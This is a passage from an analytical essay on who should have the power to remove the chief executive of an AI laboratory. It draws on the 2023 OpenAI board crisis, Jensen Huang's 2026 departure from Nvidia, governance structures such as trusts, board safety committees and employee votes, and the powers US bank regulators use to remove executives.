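WilmerHale's last finding was that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss anyone, and a board acting without cause needs only the votes. The finding is therefore compatible with the view that a sensible board could have kept Altman or dismissed him. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) recorded that Taylor, when he presented the results to reporters, added that the old board had acted in good faith.

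Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. If the review had found that he had to go, they would have been in an awkward position, because the board would have had to dismiss him again. This does not make the review wrong, and Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. But a review that starts after the chief has been reinstated cannot replace one held before the vote.

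### What the participants said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, and several of the participants testified under oath in the case. Sutskever answered questions for a day in October 2025. Selected pages, which circulate as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, describe the evidence the board had.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. One passage claimed that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this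 from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also had not spoken to several other people the memo named as witnesses. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but did not know whether anyone had.

Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations, but he said that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should have led to more investigation. One of the memo's claims concerned the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Altman had allegedly misreported whether Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the board. Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon and did not know whether the board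 had reviewed the model.

Murati apparently had first-hand knowledge of this episode. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that the court watched her video testimony at the trial in spring 2026. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department saw no need for such a review of a new model. If this was the same episode, the board could have had a direct witness to one of its most serious charges by questioning the executive it was about to promote. The testimony also makes it harder to separate candour from safety as neatly as WilmerHale did, because a chief who misreports whether a model needs a safety review misleads the people responsible for safety about what they must check.

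In testimony that Fortune (2026) quotes, Toner described the grounds as "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", and mentioned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports an earlier example from Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink. She said the board had been extremely concerned that the company released ChatGPT without any communication with the board.

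Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to stay. She confirmed that he had undermined her and played executives off against each other, but also that she had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had dismissed him. She testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own position would decide it.

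All of these witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever still held OpenAI shares, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Murati runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. Their most important statements are easier to believe because they go against those interests. Sutskever confirmed that he had called the head of a company he part-owned a liar, and Murati maintained that a rival's chief had been indispensable. Her claim about the company's collapse is weaker evidence because it also justifies her switching sides, but Sutskever remembered the executives giving the directors the same warning that weekend.

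### Why the dismissal did not last

Poor preparation is the most common explanation for the failed removal, and nobody involved seriously disputes that the directors prepared badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors assumed that Murati could run the company because she already handled much of its daily work, but they told her only the night before and did not find out whether she would defend the decision. Sutskever had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way.

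The need for secrecy partly excuses this. The directors could not sound out the staff without Altman hearing of it, and Allegro's board had kept its plan from Klaassen for much the same reason. But OpenAI's directors could still have questioned Murati properly and written down an answer to the first question any employee would ask. When employees asked it on Friday afternoon, the people on the stage had no answer.

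Employees also had money at stake. Most had equity in their contracts, and in the autumn of 2023 investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The company's collapse would have ended that sale. This is a plausible reason for nine in ten employees to want Altman back, but their signatures don't establish why they signed. The signatories complained about the directors' competence, and colleagues may have pressured reluctant employees to sign. Sutskever, who also signed, testified that he had not been worried about his own shares.

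Equity also does not explain why the threat to leave was believable, since employees who left would have given up the shares they wanted to protect. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. Someone with a million dollars in OpenAI stock would keep it if the board gave in and would have a job at Microsoft if it did not, so signing the letter carried almost no risk.

The order of events suggests that Microsoft's offer mattered a good deal. The directors were already reported to be wavering on Saturday, so the pressure began before Microsoft announced anything. But on Sunday they still felt able to appoint Shear instead of reinstating Altman. The offer and the employees' letter both appeared on Monday, and the directors gave in on Tuesday. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote at OpenAI, but together they could take away nearly everything the board governed, leaving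 it with only the company's name and some contracts.

According to Sutskever, OpenAI's directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders over the weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the merger and the other directors were more favourable, but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have given OpenAI new managers, but employees who were threatening to leave for Microsoft seem unlikely to have stayed to work for a competitor.

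The threat could sway the directors only if they minded losing the company. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed, Toner replied that allowing that could be consistent with OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Many employees found the remark outrageous, but it followed from OpenAI's structure, which put the mission above the business. In practice, though, if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building the same kind of systems, and a non-profit board would no longer have had any say over them.

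The grounds may simply have been too weak. By Sutskever's own account, no single fact in the directors' file would have settled the matter, and WilmerHale did not think the conduct required dismissal. But Murati knew most of the evidence, believed much of it, and still wanted Altman to continue. Stronger proof of the same kind would probably not have changed her mind, because she was weighing his behaviour against the company's survival. The other employees never saw the evidence. They revolted over an unexplained dismissal, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to the memo.

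The board's lack of preparation and Microsoft's job offer therefore explain more of the outcome than the grounds for dismissing Altman do. By staying silent, the board lost the staff's support in the first two days, and Microsoft's offer then turned the staff's anger into a threat that the directors could not withstand. In November 2026, three years after the dismissal, Toner argued that safety must not rest on trust in one person. Her board had depended on Altman for its information and then on Murati for its plan, and it lost control when it could rely on neither.

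### Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia

Jensen Huang left Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after 33 years as its only chief executive. Nvidia is not a frontier laboratory, but it designs the chips that most frontier models run on. The dispute over Huang concerned his personal conduct and national security rather than what he might do with an AI system. The case is still useful because Nvidia, like OpenAI, seemed to many people inseparable from its chief.

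On Sunday 8 November the board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and declared its confidence in him. According to those reports, American officials suspected that a businesswoman close to him, who had worked for one of Nvidia's customers, had links to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the spying allegations. The board said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's confidential information. The same day Huang told employees he had been unfaithful to his wife. He did not identify anyone. Outlook India's *What Happened Behind Nvidia's Closed Doors Before Jensen Huang Resigned?* points out that his admission did not establish the other allegations.

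On Tuesday the independent directors hired a former federal prosecutor, Joon Kim, and his law firm to investigate. On Wednesday the *New York Times* reported an alleged relationship between Huang and an Nvidia executive who answered directly to him, which neither Nvidia nor the two people have confirmed. The board met the same day to decide whether to oust him, according to a single source in Reuters' *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang’s future, source says* (2026).

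Accounts of what happened next conflict. Nvidia announced on Thursday that Huang "has resigned" as president, chief executive and director, and gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* reported it in the same terms. But Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the board met on Thursday and removed him, and Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's Jensen Huang Ouster* also describes a removal. Nvidia has not published minutes or disclosed whether the directors voted.

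The company's regulatory filing is probably the best evidence, because misstatements in such filings carry legal penalties. In it, the board reports accepting a resignation on Wednesday night and mentions no disagreement, according to International Business Times' *Why Did Jensen Huang Resign So Fast?*. The two versions may describe the same event. A chief who learns that most of the directors are ready to dismiss him can resign before they vote, and one reporter will call this a resignation and another an ouster. It is unknown whether anyone gave Huang that choice.

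The directors had the power to dismiss Huang. Nvidia's bylaws, which Mint sets out, allow a majority of the directors in office to dismiss any officer with or without cause. With 11 directors, this takes six votes regardless of how many attend, while four could have been enough under Delaware's default rule. Huang owned about 3.5 per cent of the shares and had no special voting stock, so he could not have replaced the board afterwards.

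His seat on the board was better protected than his job. Only shareholders could remove him as a director, and they needed a majority of the voting power to do it with cause or about two thirds without. When he resigned from all his positions at once, he gave up a seat that his colleagues could not have taken from him, and Nvidia avoided having a dismissed founder at every board meeting. A negotiated exit can therefore achieve more than a board vote, but it leaves the public unsure what happened.

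Nvidia's case also weakens some of the easy lessons from OpenAI. Nvidia's board acted even faster once it had decided to investigate, and Huang was gone two days after it hired investigators. It also gave no reason. Huang did not return within the week, so haste and silence alone cannot explain why Altman did.

The Nvidia and OpenAI cases also differed in other ways. The public had already read the allegations against Huang, whereas OpenAI's employees had to guess what Altman had done. Huang accepted his departure, at least publicly, while Altman fought his. Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, had been its finance chief since 2013 and did not try to hand the job back to Huang. No customer could have hired Nvidia's tens of thousands of employees over a weekend, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's 770.

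Nvidia's shares opened 12 or 14 per cent lower, depending on the news agency, but had recovered to about 4 per cent down by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). They had already fallen heavily earlier in the week, so the midday figure understates what the whole affair cost shareholders.

Many of Nvidia's directors had known Huang for decades, and two had sat on the board since 1993, but they still acted or prepared to act. However, they faced a public scandal, pressure from Congress and a falling share price, which made it uncomfortable to keep him. A laboratory chief who was quietly gathering power might cause none of these problems, and the directors would have to start the conflict themselves.

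### How often boards dismiss chiefs

Founders sometimes lose the top job. Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Steve Jobs to Jensen Huang* lists seven technology founders who did, including Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of WeWork, who both stepped down under pressure from investors. Altman returned within a week, Jobs came back to Apple after 12 years, and Jack Dorsey came back to Twitter after seven. But a list of famous cases doesn't show how often boards act, because nobody keeps a list of the founders who stayed.

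*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), by the finance professor Lucian Taylor, reports that large American companies dismiss about 2 per cent of their chiefs each year. At that rate, a chief has about an 18 per cent chance of being dismissed over ten years, and five laboratories would average one dismissal between them per decade.

To test whether the dismissal rate was too low, Taylor built a model in which directors are unsure how able their chief is, revise their opinion as profits come in, and dismiss the chief once a replacement looks worth the cost of the change. He then calculated how high that cost would have to be for the model to produce as few dismissals as real boards do. The average board behaved as if replacing its chief would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of this to entrenchment, meaning directors' reluctance to act, and estimated that shareholder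 value would rise by about 3 per cent without it. He inferred this reluctance by fitting the model to the data, so a different model of how directors learn could yield a different figure.

Official counts of dismissals also miss departures like Huang's, where a company announces a resignation and outsiders dispute whether it was forced. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), by Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen, estimates how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well, without sorting them into forced and voluntary. In an invented example, if 6 chiefs in 100 leave each year at companies with excellent results and 10 in 100 leave across all companies, then 4 of every 10 departures are due to poorer performance. With real data, Jenter and Lewellen put the share at 38 to 55 per cent, far more than earlier counts of forced departures had suggested. Boards are less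 passive than Taylor's 2 per cent implies, though they still seem to learn slowly about the person they have hired.

Both papers concern chiefs whose companies disappoint. Altman and Huang were running two of the most successful companies in the world, and a laboratory chief who became dangerous might well be doing the same. Research on how boards respond to bad results doesn't show how often they remove a successful chief for misconduct. Two cases cannot establish that rate either, especially when one of the companies makes chips and the other has since rebuilt the structure that failed.

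Cases in which directors consider removing a chief executive but never attempt it are even harder to count. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal. He did not plan it because it was not feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. During that year, people outside the company could not tell that a director was considering it.

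## Should a trust, a board committee or the employees hold the power?

OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman in 2023, and no outsider could vote them out. They failed because they had too little first-hand knowledge and the staff would not accept their decision. Besides the votes, a body that holds the removal power needs an independent source of information about the chief executive and members who do not depend on that person for money or jobs. It must be able to act within days, and the staff must be willing to carry out its decision. Somebody must also be able to replace its members if they misuse the power. This conflicts with independence, because whoever can replace the members can also pressure them.

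### An outside trust

A trust's main strength is its independence. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the chief executive cannot dismiss them. But they are less well placed to find out what is happening inside the company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives the trust a modest sum for its expenses. Under the charter in force before the listing, the trust was entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions. Neither the money nor the notice would help the trustees discover that a chief executive was misleading the board.

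The trust can replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief, which could delay a dismissal by weeks. If trustees had a direct power of dismissal, they could agree and act on the same day. Without it, they have to work out which of their directors will refuse to vote for dismissal, remove that director, and recruit a replacement willing to join the board in the middle of a crisis. The new director then has to study the evidence before the board votes. The chief would probably hear of the plan early on. In 2026 the trust went at least four months without replacing Jay Kreps on the board. There may have been no urgency, but the trustees would need to move much faster in a dispute over the chief. They could keep a list of candidates who have already agreed to serve.

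New directors also have to make up their own minds. In 2024 Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that directors chosen by the trust owe stockholders the same duties as any other director. This was one reason he assured worried investors that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. But the law gives directors of a public benefit corporation a lot of freedom. As Fried and Reiter explain, a court will uphold how they balance profit against the public benefit if they are informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. These duties would rarely stop a director who wanted to dismiss a chief executive on safety grounds, but a reluctant director could use them as a respectable excuse not to.

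An independent trust can also elect directors who are close to the chief executive. Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, among the directors the trust had chosen as of April 2026. The example is uncertain because, according to the October LessWrong post about Anthropic's structure, common shareholders filled her seat.

A charter could let the trust dismiss the chief directly, but the trust and the board might then keep undoing each other's appointments, as Noble feared in the Westech case. A safer charter would let the trust suspend the chief for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and leave the permanent decision to the board. This would remove most of the delay. The staff would still have to obey trustees whom most of them had never met, and no trust at an AI company has yet tested whether they would.

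### Ben & Jerry's and the case against unaccountable guardians

Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the main danger of such a trust is that nobody can remove its members. He and Reiter call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians". Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, because they lose nothing if the company collapses and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity. They may therefore act in ways that harm both the investors and their own cause.

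The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. The board looked after the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The board says it even persuaded Unilever in 2008 to drop a plan to close a factory in Vermont.

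In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever, not to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold it in the West Bank. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and several lawsuits followed. Unilever settled one of them in 2022 by giving the Israeli company permanent rights to the business, which allowed the sales the board had tried to stop to continue indefinitely. Unilever later moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the former directors have gone to court over the changes.

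The case is good evidence that guardians can defeat their own purpose, but weaker evidence of what they cost investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but a longer period leaves more time for unrelated news to move the price. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

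Other legal scholars blame the company's structure. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the two tiers left Ben & Jerry's mission exposed to a parent that nobody could restrain. The argument has some merit. The board could block some of the chief executive's decisions about the brand, such as licensing, but Unilever had the power to appoint him. The chief executive Unilever chose added a sentence to the announcement of the licence's end, promising that the ice cream would stay in Israel. The board could only send a separate statement to NBC. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing another chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism. The board could make decisions, but the chief executive who carried them out answered to Unilever. A safety body that could overrule a laboratory's chief executive but not suspend him would have the same problem.

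Lacking a financial stake also does not by itself make guardians erratic. Self-appointed trustees control the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, without comparable trouble. Fried and Reiter attribute this to the guardians' missions, which depend on money from the business. The danger comes from combining guardians whom nobody can remove with a mission that may require them to sacrifice profit. Laboratories have this combination, but only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, have ever tried it without letting investors remove the guardians. Poor preparation and Microsoft's job offer explain much of the failure at OpenAI.

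Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk. They are probably right about OpenAI, because such directors might never have tried to dismiss Altman. This would have spared the company a crisis, but it does not help anyone who wants a board that can remove a successful chief executive.

### Should investors be able to overrule the trust?

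Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure, as it stood before the listing, to OpenAI's. A large majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time. Fried told Gioino that he expects trustees to back off from a plan that investors strongly oppose. He and Reiter argue that investors would probably not use their power to rewrite the trust if humanity were really in danger, and that they might also fear public criticism or government intervention.

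The objection to a shareholder override is that it weakens the trust most when profit and safety conflict. Suppose dismissing a chief executive would cost shareholders $40 billion, while keeping him would cause expected harm of $100 billion, of which shareholders would bear $10 billion and people outside the company the rest. Society as a whole would clearly gain from dismissal, but shareholders would lose more than they saved, so they would have good reason to overrule the trust. Trustees who foresee this may never try to dismiss him. Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little.

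Investors would also know less than the trustees. Everyone could see the share price fall, but evidence that a chief executive had secretly altered a model might be too sensitive to publish.

Anthropic's listing has changed who could override the trustees. In May, Fried and Reiter expected new share sales to dilute the founders and make it harder for them to block an override. Instead, the founders' special share now carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If an override still depends on that vote, outside investors can no longer discipline the trustees without the chief's closest colleagues, who could use the override to protect him. One compromise would be to let shareholders replace the trustees for future decisions, but not use that power to cancel a pending suspension or bring back a dismissed chief.

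### The board and its safety committee

A full board can act faster than a trust because it can dismiss the chief directly. Banks and courts already accept its authority, and staff normally do too. But it depends on management for information and, at many companies, on the chief's allies for votes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required OpenAI's commercial board to have a majority of independent directors, who are neither employees nor managers. This keeps the chief's subordinates from controlling the vote, but the directors still rely on management to learn what is going on inside the company.

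OpenAI's charter gives its directors unusual freedom on safety. According to Fried and Reiter, they must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. If a chief executive had hidden dangerous test results, the directors could argue that dismissing him was a safety issue and that they had to ignore the effect on the share price. The charter does not settle whether a personnel decision can be a safety or security issue.

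A specialist committee could give the board better information. Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The safety committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. It would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend a system of safety rules to the board, require regular audits and check that management follows the rules. Fan and Nguyen concede that this would cost young companies money they need for building models, but think the risks justify it.

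Fan and Nguyen's proposal does not give the safety committee power to suspend a chief executive. Audit committees run channels through which employees can report accounting problems, and a safety committee could usefully have its own channel to hear from engineers directly. Finding members for a safety committee might be harder than finding accountants for an audit committee. Fan and Nguyen would recruit from universities, laboratories and other companies, using a public list of candidates on the website of the venture capitalists' trade association. Many people on such a list would have worked with a laboratory's founders or hope to work for them.

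Caputo would also change the teams below the board. He wants the board to approve appointments to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, not just be consulted, and wants the group's members protected from dismissal. A separate fund that does not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. His model is the Federal Reserve, which funds itself from interest on its own assets and whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. When he wrote in 2024, the advisory group's membership rotated every year, so few members had time to build experience. Caputo admits that independent teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go into beneficial products. American courts have become less willing to accept independent government agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, but the constitutional objection does not apply to a private company that gives its own teams this independence.

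The two proposals work better together. Without protected staff, a committee of outsiders would still be reading reports written by the chief executive's appointees. Caputo also cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's warning that a chief executive can get rid of any internal team unless the company's basic structure gives someone the power to oppose him.

### From stopping a release to suspending a person

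OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already stop the release of a model. A committee like it should arguably be able to suspend the chief executive as well, because it might be the first to learn that the chief executive had ignored its orders or was using an unreleased model privately.

Deciding whether to delay a model and deciding whether to suspend the chief executive require different skills. Experts who can tell whether a model helps people make weapons may have no experience of questioning witnesses or judging whether an executive lied. A wrongful suspension could also do more lasting harm than a wrongful delay. The committee can release a delayed model a month later, but hundreds of staff might leave before anyone can reverse a suspension. The chief executive would also have a new reason to keep information from the committee if any safety report could lead to suspension.

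The power might also be very broad. Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects raise safety or security questions, which gives OpenAI's committee a potential veto over much of the business. If the same test applied to people, the committee could find a reason to suspend the chief executive in almost any serious dispute.

A Delaware board can delegate its powers to a committee of its own directors, as Market Basket's did before it suspended Demoulas. OpenAI's committee, however, belongs to the Foundation, and the attorneys general insist on a chair who is not a director of the commercial company. This makes the committee more independent, but the charter would have to give it the power to suspend an officer, because the company's board cannot simply delegate that power to it.

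A more limited power would fit the committee's expertise. The committee could cut off the chief executive's access to a particular model for a few days and require the full board to meet within that time. The directors would then hear the committee's evidence about the model and decide whether to remove the chief executive.

### What employees should be able to vote on

Employees often know things about a chief executive that no outsider does. Much of the directors' evidence against Altman came from two of his senior colleagues. If a chief executive ordered engineers to build a hidden loyalty into a model, they could notice the problem before any director did, and could refuse. The board also needs employees' cooperation to carry out a dismissal.

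However, employees have reasons to protect a chief executive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that employees who own equity care more about profit than about a company's social mission. Some are loyal to the person who hired them, and others are afraid of that person. A secret ballot would help with the fear and with pressure from colleagues to sign an open letter like the one in 2023, but employees who own shares would still have a financial interest in the decision.

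Whether employees should have a vote depends on what they vote on. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and more than 700 signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Three possible rules would have worked very differently there:

- Under a rule that lets 10 per cent of employees start an inquiry, 77 people could have made the board investigate their concerns, even if everyone else supported Altman.
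- Under a rule that requires a majority of all employees to confirm a dismissal, the board would have needed 386 votes. More than 300 people who signed the letter would have had to vote the other way in secret.
- Under a rule that lets two thirds of employees veto a dismissal, 514 votes would have brought Altman back. The veto would have succeeded unless nearly 190 of the signatories changed their minds.

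Letting employees start an inquiry makes the best use of what they know, because a well-informed minority can act without first persuading the chief executive's supporters. The main risk is that a hostile faction will use inquiries to harass the chief executive, which a limit on repeated petitions would reduce. Letting employees confirm or veto a dismissal gives the decision to people whom the chief executive can hire, promote and fire. Employees who don't vote also help the chief executive if a dismissal needs their confirmation, but help the board if it stands unless they veto it.

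A veto would let employees reverse the board's decision and keep their jobs. Employees who threaten to leave usually risk something, even if Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk in 2023. This difference weakens the argument that an orderly vote is better than a revolt because employees can block a dismissal anyway.

Germany gives employees a say in dismissing executives but not the final decision. Under its *Codetermination Act* of 1976, employees elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 staff. This board appoints and removes the executives, who cannot sit on it. Removing one at the first vote takes two thirds of the members. On a board of 12 that means eight votes, so the six shareholder representatives need support from at least two employee representatives. If they don't get it, a committee drawn from both sides has a month to make a proposal, after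 which seven votes are enough. If the board is still split six to six, the chair gets a second vote. Shareholder representatives can insist on choosing the chair, so if they stay united, employees can only delay a dismissal. Works councils, which represent staff in the workplace, have no vote on it.

In Denmark, employees may elect half as many directors as shareholders do, as Fried and Reiter note in discussing Novo Nordisk. If shareholders elect six directors, employees elect three, who need the votes of two other directors for a majority.

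A few employee-elected directors could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. They would have heard complaints that never reached the outside directors, and could have warned the rest of the board how staff would react, while keeping the plan confidential. But an employee director might also warn the chief executive. German and Danish companies accept this risk, but their laws were not designed for a chief executive who might use a few hours' warning to copy a model or lock out his colleagues.

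### Shareholders and co-founders

Ordinary shareholders know little about a laboratory's internal affairs and usually need a meeting or a large number of written consents to act. They have a reason to remove a chief executive who wastes money, but much less reason to remove one who is gathering power in ways that harm other people, and they may even profit from that.

According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months if holders of two thirds of the voting power outside the Foundation agree. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held 27 per cent of the company and other holders outside the Foundation held 47 per cent. If votes follow shares, Microsoft alone had more than a third of the votes outside the Foundation and could block any such removal. The Foundation can also fill the empty seats with people of its choice,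 so Fried and Reiter expect the power to have little effect.

Co-founders are much better informed because they work with the chief executive every day. They can meet within hours, and staff are more likely to follow them than an unfamiliar trustee. But they may be the chief executive's friends or relatives, and they have often become rich together. At Anthropic, nobody outside the group can take away their special share while enough of them remain. Their testimony would be valuable, and four of the seven turning against the chief executive would be a powerful signal, but a trigger that depends on them fails if they stay loyal.

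### Separate bodies for starting, deciding and reviewing

None of these groups does well on every count.

| Holder | Knowledge of the chief's conduct | Independence from the chief | Speed | Will staff obey? | Who can replace its members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trust | Low | High | Slow if it must replace directors | Untested | The trustees, unless others can override them |
| Full board | Depends on management | Depends on who elects it | Hours or days | Usually, but not at OpenAI | Whoever elects it |
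| Safety committee | Good on models, weaker on people | High if its members are outsiders | Days | Untested for a suspension | The board or foundation above it |
| Employees | High | Mixed | Days for a ballot | Likely if most agree | The chief, through hiring and firing |
| Shareholders | Low | Varies | Weeks | Uncertain | Nobody, though shares change hands |
| Co-founders | High | Low | Hours | Likely | Usually nobody |

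The main reason to divide the work is that the groups with the best information tend to be the ones closest to the chief executive. Employees and safety staff can report concerns without having to judge their own boss, and directors can decide without having to discover everything themselves. A third body, whose reputation doesn't depend on the decision, can then review it.

Dividing the work also changes how often the process goes wrong. Suppose a board would approve 80 per cent of justified removals and 20 per cent of unjustified ones. If a second body with the same record must independently agree, wrongful removals fall from 20 to 4 per cent, but justified removals also fall, from 80 to 64 per cent. Letting several bodies start an inquiry makes it more likely that a real problem is investigated. If employees, the safety committee and the trust each have an independent 50 per cent chance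 of noticing a problem and acting on it, the chance that at least one does so is 87.5 per cent. Real bodies share information, so the gains would be smaller. Still, the calculation supports letting many groups start the process and requiring few to approve the result.

Dividing power by subject can fail, as it did at Ben & Jerry's, where the agreement gave the board control of the brand and Unilever control of operations. A licence to sell ice cream in Israel involved both, so each side could claim the decision. A trigger that divides power by stage leaves less to argue about, because the bodies act one after another. The board cannot cancel an inquiry that employees have properly started, and the safety committee has no power to dismiss anyone.

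At a laboratory with a trust, the safety committee or a tenth of the employees could start an inquiry. The independent directors would decide on suspension and removal, without the chief executive or anyone who reports to him. The trust elects some of those directors and can replace them, so it could not impartially review a dismissal it had pressed them to make. It could hear appeals only if it stayed out of the original decision. Otherwise, the case should go to an arbitrator or a court. Unilever and Ben & Jerry's used an arbitrator to settle whether Unilever could refuse to fund two charities chosen by the chair of Ben & Jerry's board. He ruled for Unilever in March 2024, and by November the board was suing Unilever over two more charities.

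## Should a government regulator be able to remove a laboratory chief?

A chief who controls the shareholder votes, as Musk does at SpaceX and Zuckerberg does at Meta, can defeat a board's attempt to remove them. A regulator could still remove that chief, because a legal order binds a company whoever owns its shares. Governments already remove bank executives this way. The main reason not to extend the power to frontier laboratories is that a government may want control of a laboratory for itself.

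### How American regulators remove a banker

Each American bank has a main federal supervisor, such as the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Section 1818(e) in Title 12 of the U.S. Code lets that agency remove a bank's chief executive, or anyone else who helps to run it, if it can show three things:

- **Misconduct.** The banker broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the agency, took part in an unsafe practice, or breached a duty of loyalty or care to the bank.
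- **Effect.** The bank suffered or will probably suffer a loss, its depositors' interests were or could be at risk, or the banker gained from the misconduct.
- **Culpability.** The banker was personally dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

If a chief executive breaks his bank's legal lending limits and the bank loses $50 million, that is misconduct with a harmful effect. The agency would struggle to show culpability if he had misread the limits once and then corrected the mistake, but it would probably succeed if he had read three warnings and carried on.

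The agency begins by delivering a written notice that states the facts and sets a hearing date, normally 30 to 60 days later. If it decides that the bank or its depositors need protection in the meantime, it can suspend the banker. The suspension takes effect on delivery, before anyone outside the agency has reviewed the evidence, and the banker then has ten days to ask a federal district court to pause it. The law treats a banker who misses the hearing as having consented to removal. Under section 1818(h), the agency must decide within 90 days once the case is ready for decision, and the banker then has 30 days to appeal to a federal appeals court.

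Even if the case is ready for decision on the day of the hearing, a suspended chief could be out of office for about six months: 60 days waiting for the hearing, 90 for the decision and 30 for the order to take effect. The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions*, a chapter of its enforcement manual, therefore reserves suspension for extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to a bank.

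A removed banker cannot work at any other insured bank without the regulators' written consent, and cannot vote for a bank's directors. The voting ban would have stopped Tarn's founder from using his shares to elect his friends.

### Why the Supreme Court allowed suspension before a hearing

Section 1818(g) lets the agency act faster against bankers who face criminal charges. If the alleged crime involves dishonesty and carries more than a year in prison, the agency can suspend the banker without proving the three-part test. It only has to find that the banker's continued service may threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. The original 1966 law gave the banker no hearing. A federal court found this unconstitutional in 1976, and two years later Congress added a hearing after the suspension.

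The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether that was enough in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). Mallen was president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa. In December 1986 a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the FDIC, which suspended him the next month without hearing him first. He asked for an immediate hearing, and the FDIC scheduled one for 19 days later. Before it took place, he persuaded a district court to block the suspension.

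The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The justices held that the need to protect depositors and public confidence justified suspending Mallen before a hearing, and that the indictment gave good assurance that the suspension was not baseless. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. The justices accepted this delay because Mallen also had an interest in a careful decision, and because a temporary suspension was unlikely to add much to the harm the indictment had done to his reputation. They also held that he had no automatic right to call witnesses in person.

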